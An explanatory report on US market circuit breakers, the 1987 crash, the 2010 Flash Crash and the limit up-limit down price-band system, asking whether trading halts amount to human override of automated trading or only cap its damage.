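# Market circuit breakers and trading halts after algorithmic crashes: human override or damage limit?

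## How automated stock markets work and what halts existed before 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or limits trading when prices move past a set threshold. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide version in 1988, a year after a record one-day fall in share prices. Regulators and exchanges tightened the rules and added new ones after two failures of automated trading. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about twenty minutes, and on August 1, 2012, a faulty program nearly ruined the broker Knight Capital. Opinions differ on whether circuit breakers show that people have kept the power to halt very fast machines, or only cap the harm the machines can do before anyone understands what is happening.

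### The order book

Stock exchanges mostly run on an order book, an electronic list of unmatched buy and sell orders. A trader enters a quantity and a price. If the book already holds an opposite order at that price or a better one, the exchange's software matches the two immediately. Otherwise, the new order waits in the book. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) defines the bid as the highest price among the waiting buy orders and the ask, or offer, as the lowest price among the waiting sell orders. The gap between the two is the spread.

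An order with a price attached is a limit order. A market order names only a quantity and takes the best price available, whatever that turns out to be. Take an invented stock with this book:

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | $40.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $40.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $40.00 | 300 |
| Buy | $39.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $39.95 | 400 |
| Buy | $39.80 | 100 |
| Buy | $0.01 | 5,000 |

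A market order to sell 200 shares fills at $40.00 and leaves the best bid unchanged. A market order to sell 1,200 shares uses up the bids in turn: 300 shares sell at $40.00, 200 at $39.99, 400 at $39.95 and 100 at $39.80. The last 200 shares sell to the only remaining buyer, who has bid one cent. The seller collects $39,960, an average of $33.30 a share, and the latest recorded price of a $40 stock is one cent, although nothing has happened to the company. If the same order had carried a limit of $39.95, 900 shares would have sold and the other 300 would have stayed in the book as the new best offer.

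The one-cent bid is realistic. Schapiro (2010), chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, explained such bids to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. Firms that did not want to trade posted "stub quotes", placeholder prices they expected no order to reach, but orders did reach them during the Flash Crash. Schapiro thought a person handling those orders would probably have stopped them, while the programs kept following their code.

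Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Selling 200 shares of the invented stock has little effect on its price, but selling 1,200 moves it a lot. Gould and colleagues cite the economist Albert Kyle's three properties of a liquid market: a small cost of getting in and out, a large quantity available near the current price, and a quick recovery after a shock that carries no information. A trading halt depends on that recovery because it can help only if new buyers turn up while trading is stopped.

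### Market makers and high-frequency traders

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same stock and earn the spread. The price may fall while they hold shares, and the person selling to them may know something they do not. Exchanges traditionally gave some market makers privileged access and in return required them to keep providing liquidity in a falling market and to avoid trades that would push the price further.

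By 2010 high-frequency traders had largely taken over this work. These firms' programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. According to Schapiro, the firms usually rent space for their servers beside the exchange's own machines, cancel most orders soon after sending them, and try to end the day holding almost nothing. One firm could make more than a million trades in a day, and estimates of the group's share of US stock trading were often half or more.

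She observes that each safety check in a trading program slows it down, so firms competing on speed have a reason to use fewer checks. She also notes that many of these firms had no duty to stay in the market. Their programs look for patterns in past trading, and the firms may set them to shut down when events no longer fit those patterns. An order book can therefore look deep all morning and then empty within seconds, when sellers most need buyers.

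### One stock, many venues

No single order book holds all the orders for a US share. In 1975 Congress told the SEC to foster a national system of competing, linked venues in place of one dominant exchange. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, whose trade-through rule bars a venue from executing a trade at a worse price than another venue displays and can fill immediately. The rule removed protection from slow, manual quotations, and all the exchanges that used them automated. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1% of trading in its listed stocks in 2005. By 2009, according to Schapiro, it handled 25.1%.

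Trading has scattered further since then. The three biggest exchange groups together handled 45.1% of US share volume in February 2026, according to *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026), a monthly survey by the securities industry association SIFMA. Off-exchange trading reached 50.6% of volume in 2025, as Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* reports, and most of that went through dealers who trade with customers from their own holdings. The trade-through rule may disappear, since the SEC proposed rescinding it in June 2026, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported in October that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

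When one venue stops trading a stock, other venues can keep trading it. The NYSE learned this with its liquidity replenishment points. When a stock moved by roughly 1% to 3% within 30 seconds, the exchange switched it from automatic to manual trading while its designated market maker looked for more orders. Quotations in this slow mode were not immediately available, so the trade-through rule no longer protected them, and every other venue could keep trading at lower prices. After May 6, 2010, some market participants told the SEC that the slow mode had drained liquidity by sending orders elsewhere, while others thought it had attracted buyers. Schapiro did not resolve the disagreement.

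Even a halt that binds every venue does not reach them all at once. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange operator IEX, traced a market-wide halt in March 2020. The exchange that lists a stock stopped trading it first and sent a message to the central data feeds, which passed it on to the other venues. One venue matched a trade in eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after the listing exchange had stopped. Connault judged the delay largely harmless.

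### The 1987 crash and the first market-wide halts

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. A single exchange with human traders on a floor then dominated the market, and Schapiro later cited the crash as proof that automated trading is not the only possible cause of a collapse. Mechanical selling still played a large part. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), whose report is known as the Brady Report after its chairman, blamed much of the fall on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which funds sell as prices drop to limit their losses. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock that day, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion through stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index. Other investors expected more such selling and sold ahead of it. The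 task force used the phrase "illusion of liquidity" to describe each fund's assumption that it could sell quickly, which was true only as long as the others did not try to do the same.

The NYSE had no circuit breakers in 1987, as the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) notes, but trading still broke down. On October 20 the exchange's electronic order system was overloaded, many stocks stopped trading because sell orders swamped buy orders, and the main options and index futures exchanges in Chicago suspended trading. Rumours spread that clearinghouses, the bodies that settle trades and stand behind them, had failed. The task force concluded that halts would happen in any case, and that planned ones would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". It argued that a planned halt would let firms check who could still pay and give buyers time to notice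 bargains. Large funds would also know in advance that they could not sell unlimited amounts at once. The task force conceded that halts might trap investors and disrupt hedging. It insisted that stocks, options and futures had to stop together, because traders treated them as one market.

The exchanges introduced such halts in October 1988. Accounts of this history often give the original thresholds as falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, but those came ten years later. The first version counted points on the Dow:

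| Adopted | Fall in the Dow that stopped trading | Length of the halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1988 | 250 points (then about 12%) | 1 hour |
| | 400 points (then about 19%) | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | 250 points (by then 4.5%) | 30 minutes |
| | 400 points (by then 7%) | 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 points | 30 minutes |
| | 550 points | 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10% | 1 hour; 30 minutes from 2:00 p.m.; none from 2:30 p.m. |
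| | 20% | 2 hours; 1 hour from 1:00 p.m.; rest of the day from 2:00 p.m. |
| | 30% | Rest of the day |

Share prices rose for most of the 1990s while the point thresholds stayed the same, so a rule meant for a crash like that of 1987 came to cover an ordinary bad day. On October 27, 1997, after steep falls in Asian markets, the Dow dropped 350 points by 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for the first time under the rule. That was a loss of 4.54%, which the index had matched or exceeded on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. Prices then fell faster than before the halt and hit the 550-point threshold at 3:30 p.m., which closed the market half an hour early. The Dow rose 4.71% the next day.

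SEC staff interviewed the most active firms for the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). All of them thought the first halt unnecessary, and most had waited it out. The staff were more concerned about the second threshold. Large US stocks fell by 0.03% a minute before the first halt and 0.10% a minute after it. Nearly every firm said that traders had hurried to sell before the market shut, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. The staff thought this plausible but did not draw a conclusion from one afternoon's data, since prices might have fallen just as fast in a panic without a threshold.

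The exchanges switched the triggers from points to percentages the following April and agreed to recalculate the levels every quarter. The new levels were about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. No decline triggered a halt under these rules in the next twelve years, not even the Flash Crash, when the Dow was down 9.16% at its worst. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading by then, because the 10% trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

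Exchanges also halted single stocks almost daily while companies released important news, and the NYSE had some limits on program trading, the use of computers to trade whole baskets of stocks. But in early 2010 the United States had no rule that halted trading in a single stock on every venue because its price had moved too far.

### Override, pre-set stop and damage limit

Schapiro argued for filling that gap because people, unlike programs, can make sense of events that nobody foresaw, so a pause should last long enough for traders to examine the market and their own algorithms. Connault makes a similar point about the 15-minute halts of 2020, since computers do not need that long to reopen a market. But a halt that gives people time to think is not necessarily one that people chose. On October 27, 1997, the firms at the centre of the market thought trading should continue, but the rule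 stopped it anyway. Three terms help distinguish these cases.

An **override** is people's power to stop or reverse an automated system while it is running, using their own judgement, and to keep it stopped. For example, a shopper who sees a child's shoelace caught in an escalator can press the red button, and the escalator stays off until a member of staff decides it is safe and restarts it with a key.

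A **pre-set stop** is a stop that people specify in advance and a machine carries out. For example, an electric kettle switches itself off when the water boils, whether or not anyone is in the kitchen.

A **damage limit** caps the amount or speed of harm but leaves the system running. If a bank card has a daily withdrawal limit of $500, a thief who steals it can take $500 today and another $500 tomorrow.

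The terms overlap. The bank chose the card limit in advance and a machine enforces it, so it has something in common with the kettle. A label alone settles little, and it is more useful to put the same four questions to any halt:

1. Who decides to stop? It could be an official watching the market that day, or a committee that chose a number years earlier.
2. How fast does the stop take effect? Some exchanges were already answering orders in under a millisecond in 2010, so a halt that takes a minute to arrange lets a great many trades through.
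3. What exactly stops? It might be one firm's orders, one stock on one venue, one stock everywhere, or the whole market. Traders may still be able to enter and cancel orders in the meantime.
4. Who decides when and how trading restarts? A timer can reopen a market whose problem nobody has yet understood. Someone who can stop a system but has no say over the restart holds only part of an override.

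## The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, minute by minute

The Flash Crash started in one futures market in Chicago and spread to thousands of stocks within minutes. Most of the evidence comes from the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. They published preliminary findings on May 18, 2010, and a final report on September 30. Both appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

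Share prices had been sliding since the morning as investors worried about European government debt. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the Dow lost 161 points, or 1.5%, between 9:30 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. The staff considered the day bad but not extraordinary until about 2:40 p.m.

| Time (p.m., New York) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 futures contracts |
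| 2:37–2:38 | Two Nasdaq exchanges stop routing orders to a rival, NYSE Arca, citing slow replies |
| About 2:40 | The fall in share and futures prices suddenly speeds up |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with about 200 more than they began with |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45–2:47 | The main share indexes reach their lows |
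| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares trade at $39.37, 36% below their 2:40 price |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes |
| 3:08 | The futures are nearly back to their level before the drop |

### A program that ignored the price

The contracts were E-minis, futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $56,000 that day. They trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic market. The fund company owned a large portfolio of shares and wanted a hedge, a position that would gain if share prices fell. The 75,000 contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The staff did not name the company, but PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) repeated a claim by an unnamed Associated Press source that it was Waddell & Reed.

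The company used a program to sell the contracts at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If volume rose from 50,000 contracts in one minute to 150,000 in another, the program's target for the following minute would rise from 4,500 to 13,500. This approach is reasonable when heavy trading means many buyers are present. But volume also rises when firms pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster even though nobody new is buying.

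High-frequency traders, other short-term dealers and longer-term investors bought many of the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it costs more. They bought the falling futures and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that tracks the S&P 500. Those sales spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

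Short-term dealers could absorb only a little of the selling. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used CFTC records that identified the accounts behind every E-mini trade. Its journal version puts the dealers' combined net holdings at no more than 6,000 contracts at any time, while the program had sold about 35,000 by 2:45. Once high-frequency traders had reached their limits, they began selling too, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All this trading counted towards the volume that set the program's pace.

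At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% since the program began.

### The five-second pause

Many traders leave stop-loss orders with an exchange. A stop-loss order to sell stays inactive until the price falls to a level the trader chose. If many of these orders have trigger prices close together, each sale can lower the price enough to activate the next order.

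CME had an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic against this kind of chain reaction. If the next trade would activate a series of stop-loss orders that would carry the price outside a set range, the exchange's software stopped matching orders for five seconds. For the E-mini, the range was six index points in either direction, a little over half a percent that day. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The software then found a new price through the same kind of auction that opened the trading day, and normal trading resumed.

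Stop Logic triggers when waiting orders are about to cause a sufficient fall, regardless of how far the price has already dropped, so the E-mini could lose 5% in 13 minutes before the pause came. CME originally built the safeguard for thin overnight trading, but it had also triggered several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

The E-mini's price began rising immediately after the pause, from a low of 1,056 to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. It recovered because buyers came back, even though the sell program was still running. The program sold roughly 40,000 contracts during the recovery, more than it had sold during the decline.

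CME said the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter new orders. This is plausible, and the timing fits to the second. But by 2:45 the E-mini was also much cheaper than it had been fifteen minutes earlier, so bargain hunters might have arrived without a pause. One event is not enough to separate the two explanations.

The Dow's 9.16% fall did not trigger a market-wide halt. The 10% trigger had lapsed at 2:30, and the fall was too small to reach it anyway. Only the 20% and 30% triggers still applied, and either would have closed the market for the rest of the day. CME also limited daily falls in index futures to 10%, but the E-mini's low was about 9.3% below the previous day's settlement price.

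### The second crisis, in individual shares

While the futures recovered, hundreds of shares and ETFs kept falling. The final staff report describes this as a second liquidity crisis. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically when prices moved too far, so that employees could check the data and the firm's risks before resuming. The sudden fall in the indexes triggered these pauses at many firms at about the same time. Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and others stayed out altogether.

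Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but an order book consists of such firms' orders, and it emptied when many of them withdrew together. The extent of the withdrawal is uncertain. The CFTC and SEC staff collected figures on the ten largest suppliers of liquidity at each exchange. As a group, these firms supplied more shares than they took throughout the hour, and they supplied more as volume rose. But the staff warned that a total could hide large differences between firms and that the figures covered quantities, not prices. A firm offering to buy a $40 share for $20 would therefore still count as a supplier of liquidity.

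When the real bids were gone, sellers traded against placeholder bids known as stub quotes, making 7,416 trades at five cents or less. Some buyers paid up to $100,000 a share because only a placeholder offer was left. The exchange BATS handled about a sixth of all trades between 2:40 and 3:00, but only 5.3% of those that the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, later cancelled as clearly erroneous. The staff suggested that this might be because BATS did not renew stub quotes after traders hit them.

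Only 300 of the 20,761 cancelled trades took place before 2:45, with 11,446 in the next five minutes and 4,703 in the five minutes after that. Most of the wildest stock prices in this second crisis therefore came after the pause in Chicago. CME could stop all E-mini trading at once because the contracts traded in one place, but its pause did not bind any of the venues that traded shares.

The two markets also handled stop-loss orders differently. CME turned every activated stop-loss order into a limit order, which for the E-mini could trade at most 12 points below the price that activated it. In the stock market, many stop-loss orders became market orders, which could execute at any price, even one cent. Retail investors had placed many of these stop-loss orders to protect themselves against a falling market.

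The damage was severe but narrow. About 86% of US-listed securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. Exchanges cancelled trades in 326 securities out of 7,878, and these were a lopsided group:

| Group | Securities in the group | Securities with cancelled trades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dow | 30 | 0 |
| S&P 500 | 500 | 12 |
| Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies | 2,000 | 30 |
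| ETFs | 838 | 227 |

ETFs made up about a tenth of all securities but 70% of those with cancelled trades. The staff considered several reasons. Firms that make markets in ETFs normally hedge by trading the shares the fund holds, which is hard to do when the prices of those shares are changing rapidly. Large investors also use ETFs to get out of the market quickly, and retail investors may have left many stop-loss orders on them. Almost all ETFs also had their main listing on NYSE Arca, and the two Nasdaq exchanges had stopped sending orders there. The staff doubted that this routing change mattered much, since brokers could still send orders to NYSE Arca directly.

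The NYSE's slow mode was active in about 1,000 securities between 2:30 and 3:00. The exchange did not have to cancel any trades on its own book, but other venues had to cancel trades in 56 NYSE-listed securities, so the slow mode protected only the orders that stayed at the NYSE. Nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the NYSE at all, so the slow mode can explain only a small part of the damage, even if it drained liquidity, as its critics said.

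### The dispute over causes

The final staff report put the sell program near the centre of its account, along with an already nervous market and a shortage of buyers. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, responded to the report in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Disagreement since then has mostly been about how much each factor contributed.

CME objected to the weight given to the sell program. It pointed out that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. More than half of the program's sales came while prices were rising. In the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the low, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales.

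These figures weaken the staff's account less than they appear to. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell when volume grew quickly. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share would be only 4.5%. Volume is also a poor measure of selling pressure when dealers can trade 27,000 contracts and keep 200. The program only sold, and it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. CME is still right that others also sold heavily and that the hedge was a legitimate trade. The fund company and others had made hedges of similar size before without a crash.

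The evidence on high-frequency traders is more mixed. In the 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms had worsened the crash but not caused it. When a price was about to drop, their programs tended to sell to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders could. This speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but on May 6, with few buyers left, it helped drain the order book.

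The journal version is more cautious. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in prices and in traders' holdings on May 6 with those on the three previous days. During the crash, the relationship between the two changed for slower market makers but not for high-frequency traders, so high-frequency traders seem to have traded much as they always did. That is compatible with the earlier claim, since the same trading can do much more harm in a thin market than in a deep one.

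Such a crash can happen without bad news about companies. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by Huang and Wang in which market makers keep too little capacity for a rare surge in selling, because staying in the market all day is costly. When a surge comes, more buyers appear only after the price has fallen far enough to compensate them for the risk.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more emphasis on the split between markets. As Kirilenko and colleagues summarize their argument, arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. If so, buyers of SPY could no longer help absorb the futures sales, and the E-mini fell further than it would have in a connected market. Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the sell program's orders were market orders, which took whatever bids were available. This contradicts the data firm Nanex's earlier argument that the program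 only placed offers and waited for buyers to take them.

On April 21, 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors brought 22 criminal counts against the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao, including fraud and market manipulation, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could trade against them. A large fake sell order can frighten other traders into lowering their prices. Sarao had placed such orders in the E-mini market shortly before the crash, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

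His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. Economists who examined the day's orders and data feeds considered it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused it, or that he could have foreseen it. They found the data consistent with the staff's explanation that a large order was carried out in an unusually disruptive way in a fragile market. That explanation has held up best for the fall in the futures. Explaining the collapse of individual shares also requires the firms' internal pauses, the stub quotes and the stop-loss orders.

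In this account, the crash did not require any program to malfunction. The sell program followed its instructions, the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern, and the firms' internal pauses triggered as intended. A supervisor looking for a malfunctioning program to switch off would probably not have found one.

### What machines stopped and what people stopped

| Stop | Who or what triggered it | What stopped | Who restarted trading |
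| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CME's Stop Logic | Exchange software | All E-mini trading | Exchange software, after five seconds |
| NYSE slow mode | Exchange software | Automatic trading at the NYSE in about 1,000 securities | The exchange, after its market makers had looked for more orders |
| Trading firms' internal pauses | Each firm's software | That firm's own orders | The firm's employees, if they chose to |
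| Market-wide halt | Not triggered | Nothing | – |

Automated systems triggered every trading pause that took effect in those minutes. No official halted the market, and the sell program ran until its order was complete. Officials had very little time to intervene, because the sharp fall in the indexes lasted about five minutes, and regulators could not see at the time who was selling. Even afterwards, CFTC and SEC staff had to combine exchange and broker records that used different formats and different names for the same trader.

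People did use their judgement inside the trading firms. After the software stopped a firm's trading, its employees could keep it stopped for as long as they liked. This gave them much of the power of an override, but only over their own firm's orders. Many stayed out of the market, which protected their employers but left other investors' orders to trade against stub quotes. Nobody was responsible for weighing these decisions against their effect on the whole market.

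Most proposed remedies relied on more automatic stops. CME wanted the stock market to adopt something like Stop Logic. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended short automatic pauses followed by coordinated reopenings, and gave the five-second pause as an example. By May 18, the CFTC and SEC staff expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual stocks, with pauses long enough for human traders as well as programs to enter new orders.

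## Price bands for single stocks: the limit up-limit down system

On June 10, 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC (2010) approved the first new trading halt. The rules made every US venue pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% or more in the previous five minutes. Sellers could turn to other venues during the NYSE's slow mode, but not during this pause.

At first the rules covered only stocks in the S&P 500. In September 2010 the exchanges added some ETFs and the rest of the Russell 1000, an index of larger companies. They added nearly all other stocks in June 2011. According to FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*, the original pauses also did not operate in the first 15 minutes of trading or the last 25.

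### A pause that came after the bad trade

The weakness of these rules showed within days. On June 16, an erroneous trade took Washington Post Company shares from about $460 to $919.18 and triggered the first pause, as Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010) recounts. On June 29, a single trade worth only about $29,000 stopped trading in Citigroup, one of the country's largest banks. Finextra's *Circuit breaker called into action after Citi trade spooks market* describes a trade of 8,820 shares at $3.3174, 12.7% below the previous trade. The NYSE later cancelled the trade.

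Shares of Progress Energy, a utility company, dropped from about $44.50 to $4.57 on the afternoon of September 27 before the pause took hold, according to Fortune's *Progress Energy joins flash crash crowd* (2010). Nasdaq cancelled about 57 trades and said that a trading firm had entered the wrong limit price.

The pauses worked as written in all three cases. But a pause triggered by a 10% move can start only after someone has traded at the bad price. One typing error could stop a healthy market, and the exchange still had to undo the trades.

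The limit up-limit down system (LULD) is meant to block a bad trade before it executes. It gives each stock a moving range of permitted prices, and trading pauses only if the market stays at the edge of that range. With a 5% band around $3.80, no venue could have traded Citigroup below $3.61 that afternoon, so the mistaken order could not have executed at $3.3174.

The exchanges and FINRA proposed the system in April 2011. The SEC approved it on May 31, 2012, as a one-year pilot to replace the earlier pauses (Federal Register, 2012). It started on April 8, 2013, and the SEC made it permanent in April 2019. A separate rule addressed stub quotes from late 2010 by requiring market makers to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best price.

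Most of the 18 letters the SEC received supported the plan or its aims. CME, which had wanted the stock market to copy its Stop Logic, was one of the few opponents. It thought the design was too complicated and warned that stopping individual stocks while the rest of the market traded would distort the indexes calculated from them. It preferred market-wide halts combined with automatic controls like its own. The exchanges replied that they would learn from the pilot and that investors should not have to wait for coordination with the futures and options markets.

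### How the bands move

Nasdaq and the Securities Industry Automation Corporation are the processors that run the central data feeds for US stocks. They calculate the price bands for every stock between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the full current rules.

The calculation starts from the reference price, which is the mean price of eligible trades over the past five minutes. Each trade counts equally, whatever its size. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, objected that traders could shift an unweighted mean by splitting up their orders. It asked the exchanges to weight trades by volume. The exchanges kept the simple mean because they thought it would reduce the effect of an erroneous trade.

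The processors recalculate the mean continuously, but a new reference price replaces the old one only when the two differ by at least 1%, and it then stays in force for at least 30 seconds. This reduces the number of messages, but the reference price can be almost 1% out of date. SIFMA pointed out that a 5% band could therefore sit only about 4% away from the market price.

The bands themselves are simple:

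band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For a stock with a reference price of $25.00 and a percentage of 5%, the lower band is $23.75 and the upper band is $26.25. The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, along with the more heavily traded ETFs. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

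| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

These percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or less. The plan also widens the bands for funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily movement, and it widens them by the same multiple. A fund that triples an index's movement and costs more than $3.00 has 30% bands.

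Every venue must prevent trades outside the bands. The main exceptions are the listing exchange's opening, reopening and closing auctions, because there may be good reason for a stock to open far from its last price.

The bands would have prevented the one-cent sales in the invented example of the $40 stock, where a market order to sell 1,200 shares ended with 200 sold for one cent each. With a reference price of $40.00 and a 5% band, nothing can trade below $38.00. The first 1,000 shares still sell for $39.80 or more, but the remaining 200 can't sell to the one-cent bidder. If the exchange offers those 200 shares at $38.00, the stock enters a limit state.

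### Fifteen seconds, then five minutes

A falling stock enters a limit state, which starts the countdown, when the best offer across all venues equals the lower band. This indicates a shortage of buyers, because the cheapest seller is already asking the lowest permitted price and nobody has agreed to pay it. A rising stock enters a limit state when the best bid equals the upper band.

For the $25.00 stock, with bands at $23.75 and $26.25, the possibilities look like this:

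| Best bid | Best offer | State of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $24.95 | $25.05 | Normal trading |
| $23.50 | $23.75 | Limit state at the lower band |
| $26.25 | $26.75 | Limit state at the upper band |
| $23.50 | $26.00 | Straddle state: the bid is below the lower band |
| $26.00 | $26.75 | Straddle state: the offer is above the upper band |

During a limit state, the processors stop updating the bands, but trading can continue at permitted prices. If buyers take every share on offer at the lower band within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel those offers, the limit state ends and the processors publish new bands. Otherwise the listing exchange must declare a trading pause, which applies to every venue.

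Investors disagreed about the 15-second wait. The fund company Vanguard and the Investment Company Institute, a trade association for funds, suggested 30 seconds, and the institute argued that most investors could not take in the news and react in 15. Others thought five seconds would be plenty for modern trading systems and worried that a longer wait would unsettle the options market. The exchanges kept 15 as a compromise between allowing time for new orders and limiting the uncertainty. Fifteen seconds is a short time for a person to read an alert, work out what has happened and place an order, so programs are likely to place most of the orders that avert a halt.

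Only the straddle state leaves room for judgement in this sequence. Commenters noticed that a stock could in practice stop trading without entering a limit state. If the best bid for the $25.00 stock falls to $23.50 while the best offer stays at $26.00, no one may trade with that buyer, but the 15-second countdown does not start. The exchanges responded by allowing the listing exchange to declare a pause during a straddle state if trading in the stock looks abnormal, which the SEC's order describes as a "manual override function".

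This power allows officials to start a pause, but not to lift the bands or keep the stock trading when the 15 seconds run out. Officials also could not have considered each straddle state individually, since there were 1,038,459 in 2025, or more than 4,100 on an average trading day. Most do not call for a pause, since they often reflect only wide quotes in a quiet stock.

During a trading pause nobody can trade the stock, although venues may still display bids and offers. After five minutes, the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction, which matches buyers and sellers at a single price. The exchange sets limits on that price, known as collars, and can extend the auction. The reopening price becomes the new reference price. If a pause is still running in the last ten minutes of the day, the stock goes straight to the closing auction.

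If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening the stock, other venues can resume trading, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The price bands are three times their usual width for the first 30 seconds after trading resumes.

The system therefore combines two of the kinds of stop this report distinguishes. The bands are a damage limit, since they block extreme prices while trading continues. The pause is a pre-set stop, because the listing exchange must declare it when the countdown ends, even if its staff think the new price is right.

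### A limit on speed

The bands move with the stock's price, so they do not limit how far it can fall in a day.

Suppose a stock has been trading at $25.00 and then falls in a straight line for five minutes, with trades evenly spaced. Let *d* be the fraction of its price that it loses. The latest price is 25 × (1 − *d*). The mean over the five minutes is halfway between the first price and the last, or 25 × (1 − *d*/2). The price meets a 5% lower band when it is 95% of that mean:

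(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d*/2) = 0.95

The solution is *d* ≈ 0.095. The stock can fall 9.5%, to $22.62, before it reaches the band, because by then the mean has dropped to $23.81 and lowered the band.

A faster fall meets the band sooner, since the mean has had less time to adjust. If the stock was steady at $25.00 beforehand and the reference price is always up to date, the figures are:

| Duration of the fall | Fall needed to reach a 5% band | Price at that point |
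| --- | --- | --- |
| An instant | 5.0% | $23.75 |
| 1 minute | 5.5% | $23.62 |
| 3 minutes | 7.0% | $23.25 |
| 5 minutes | 9.5% | $22.62 |

In practice the reference price may be nearly 1% too high in a falling market, which lowers the five-minute figure to about 8%. For a Tier 2 stock with 10% bands, the same calculation with an up-to-date reference price gives about 18%.

The bands in effect limit how fast a stock's price can move without capping the total move, so a slower fall may never reach them. If the stock loses 5% every five minutes, it never comes close enough to the band to trigger a limit state, but after an hour it has lost 46% of its value and trades at $13.51.

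On May 6, 2010, the E-mini lost 5.1% over 13 minutes, on average too slowly to reach a moving 5% band, even if one had covered futures. Procter & Gamble lost 36% in about seven minutes, and such a band would have triggered a pause during that fall.

Even a very fast fall can continue after a pause, because the reopening auction sets a new reference price and the bands start again from there. A company whose main product has just failed can lose most of its value in a day, with several pauses on the way down. The SEC's order describes this as part of the design. Under the order, the bands are meant to block errors and brief gaps in liquidity, while the pauses make room for "more fundamental price moves".

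The trading firm GETCO suggested measuring the bands from the previous day's close, as futures markets do, which would have limited how far a price could move in a day. This would have been simpler and would have stopped slow slides as well as sudden ones. But it would also have blocked trading whenever a company's value had really changed by more than the permitted amount, and the exchanges wanted bands that could adjust during the day.

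### How often the system acts

Limit states and pauses are a routine part of the trading day. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 |
| Average pauses per trading day | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% |

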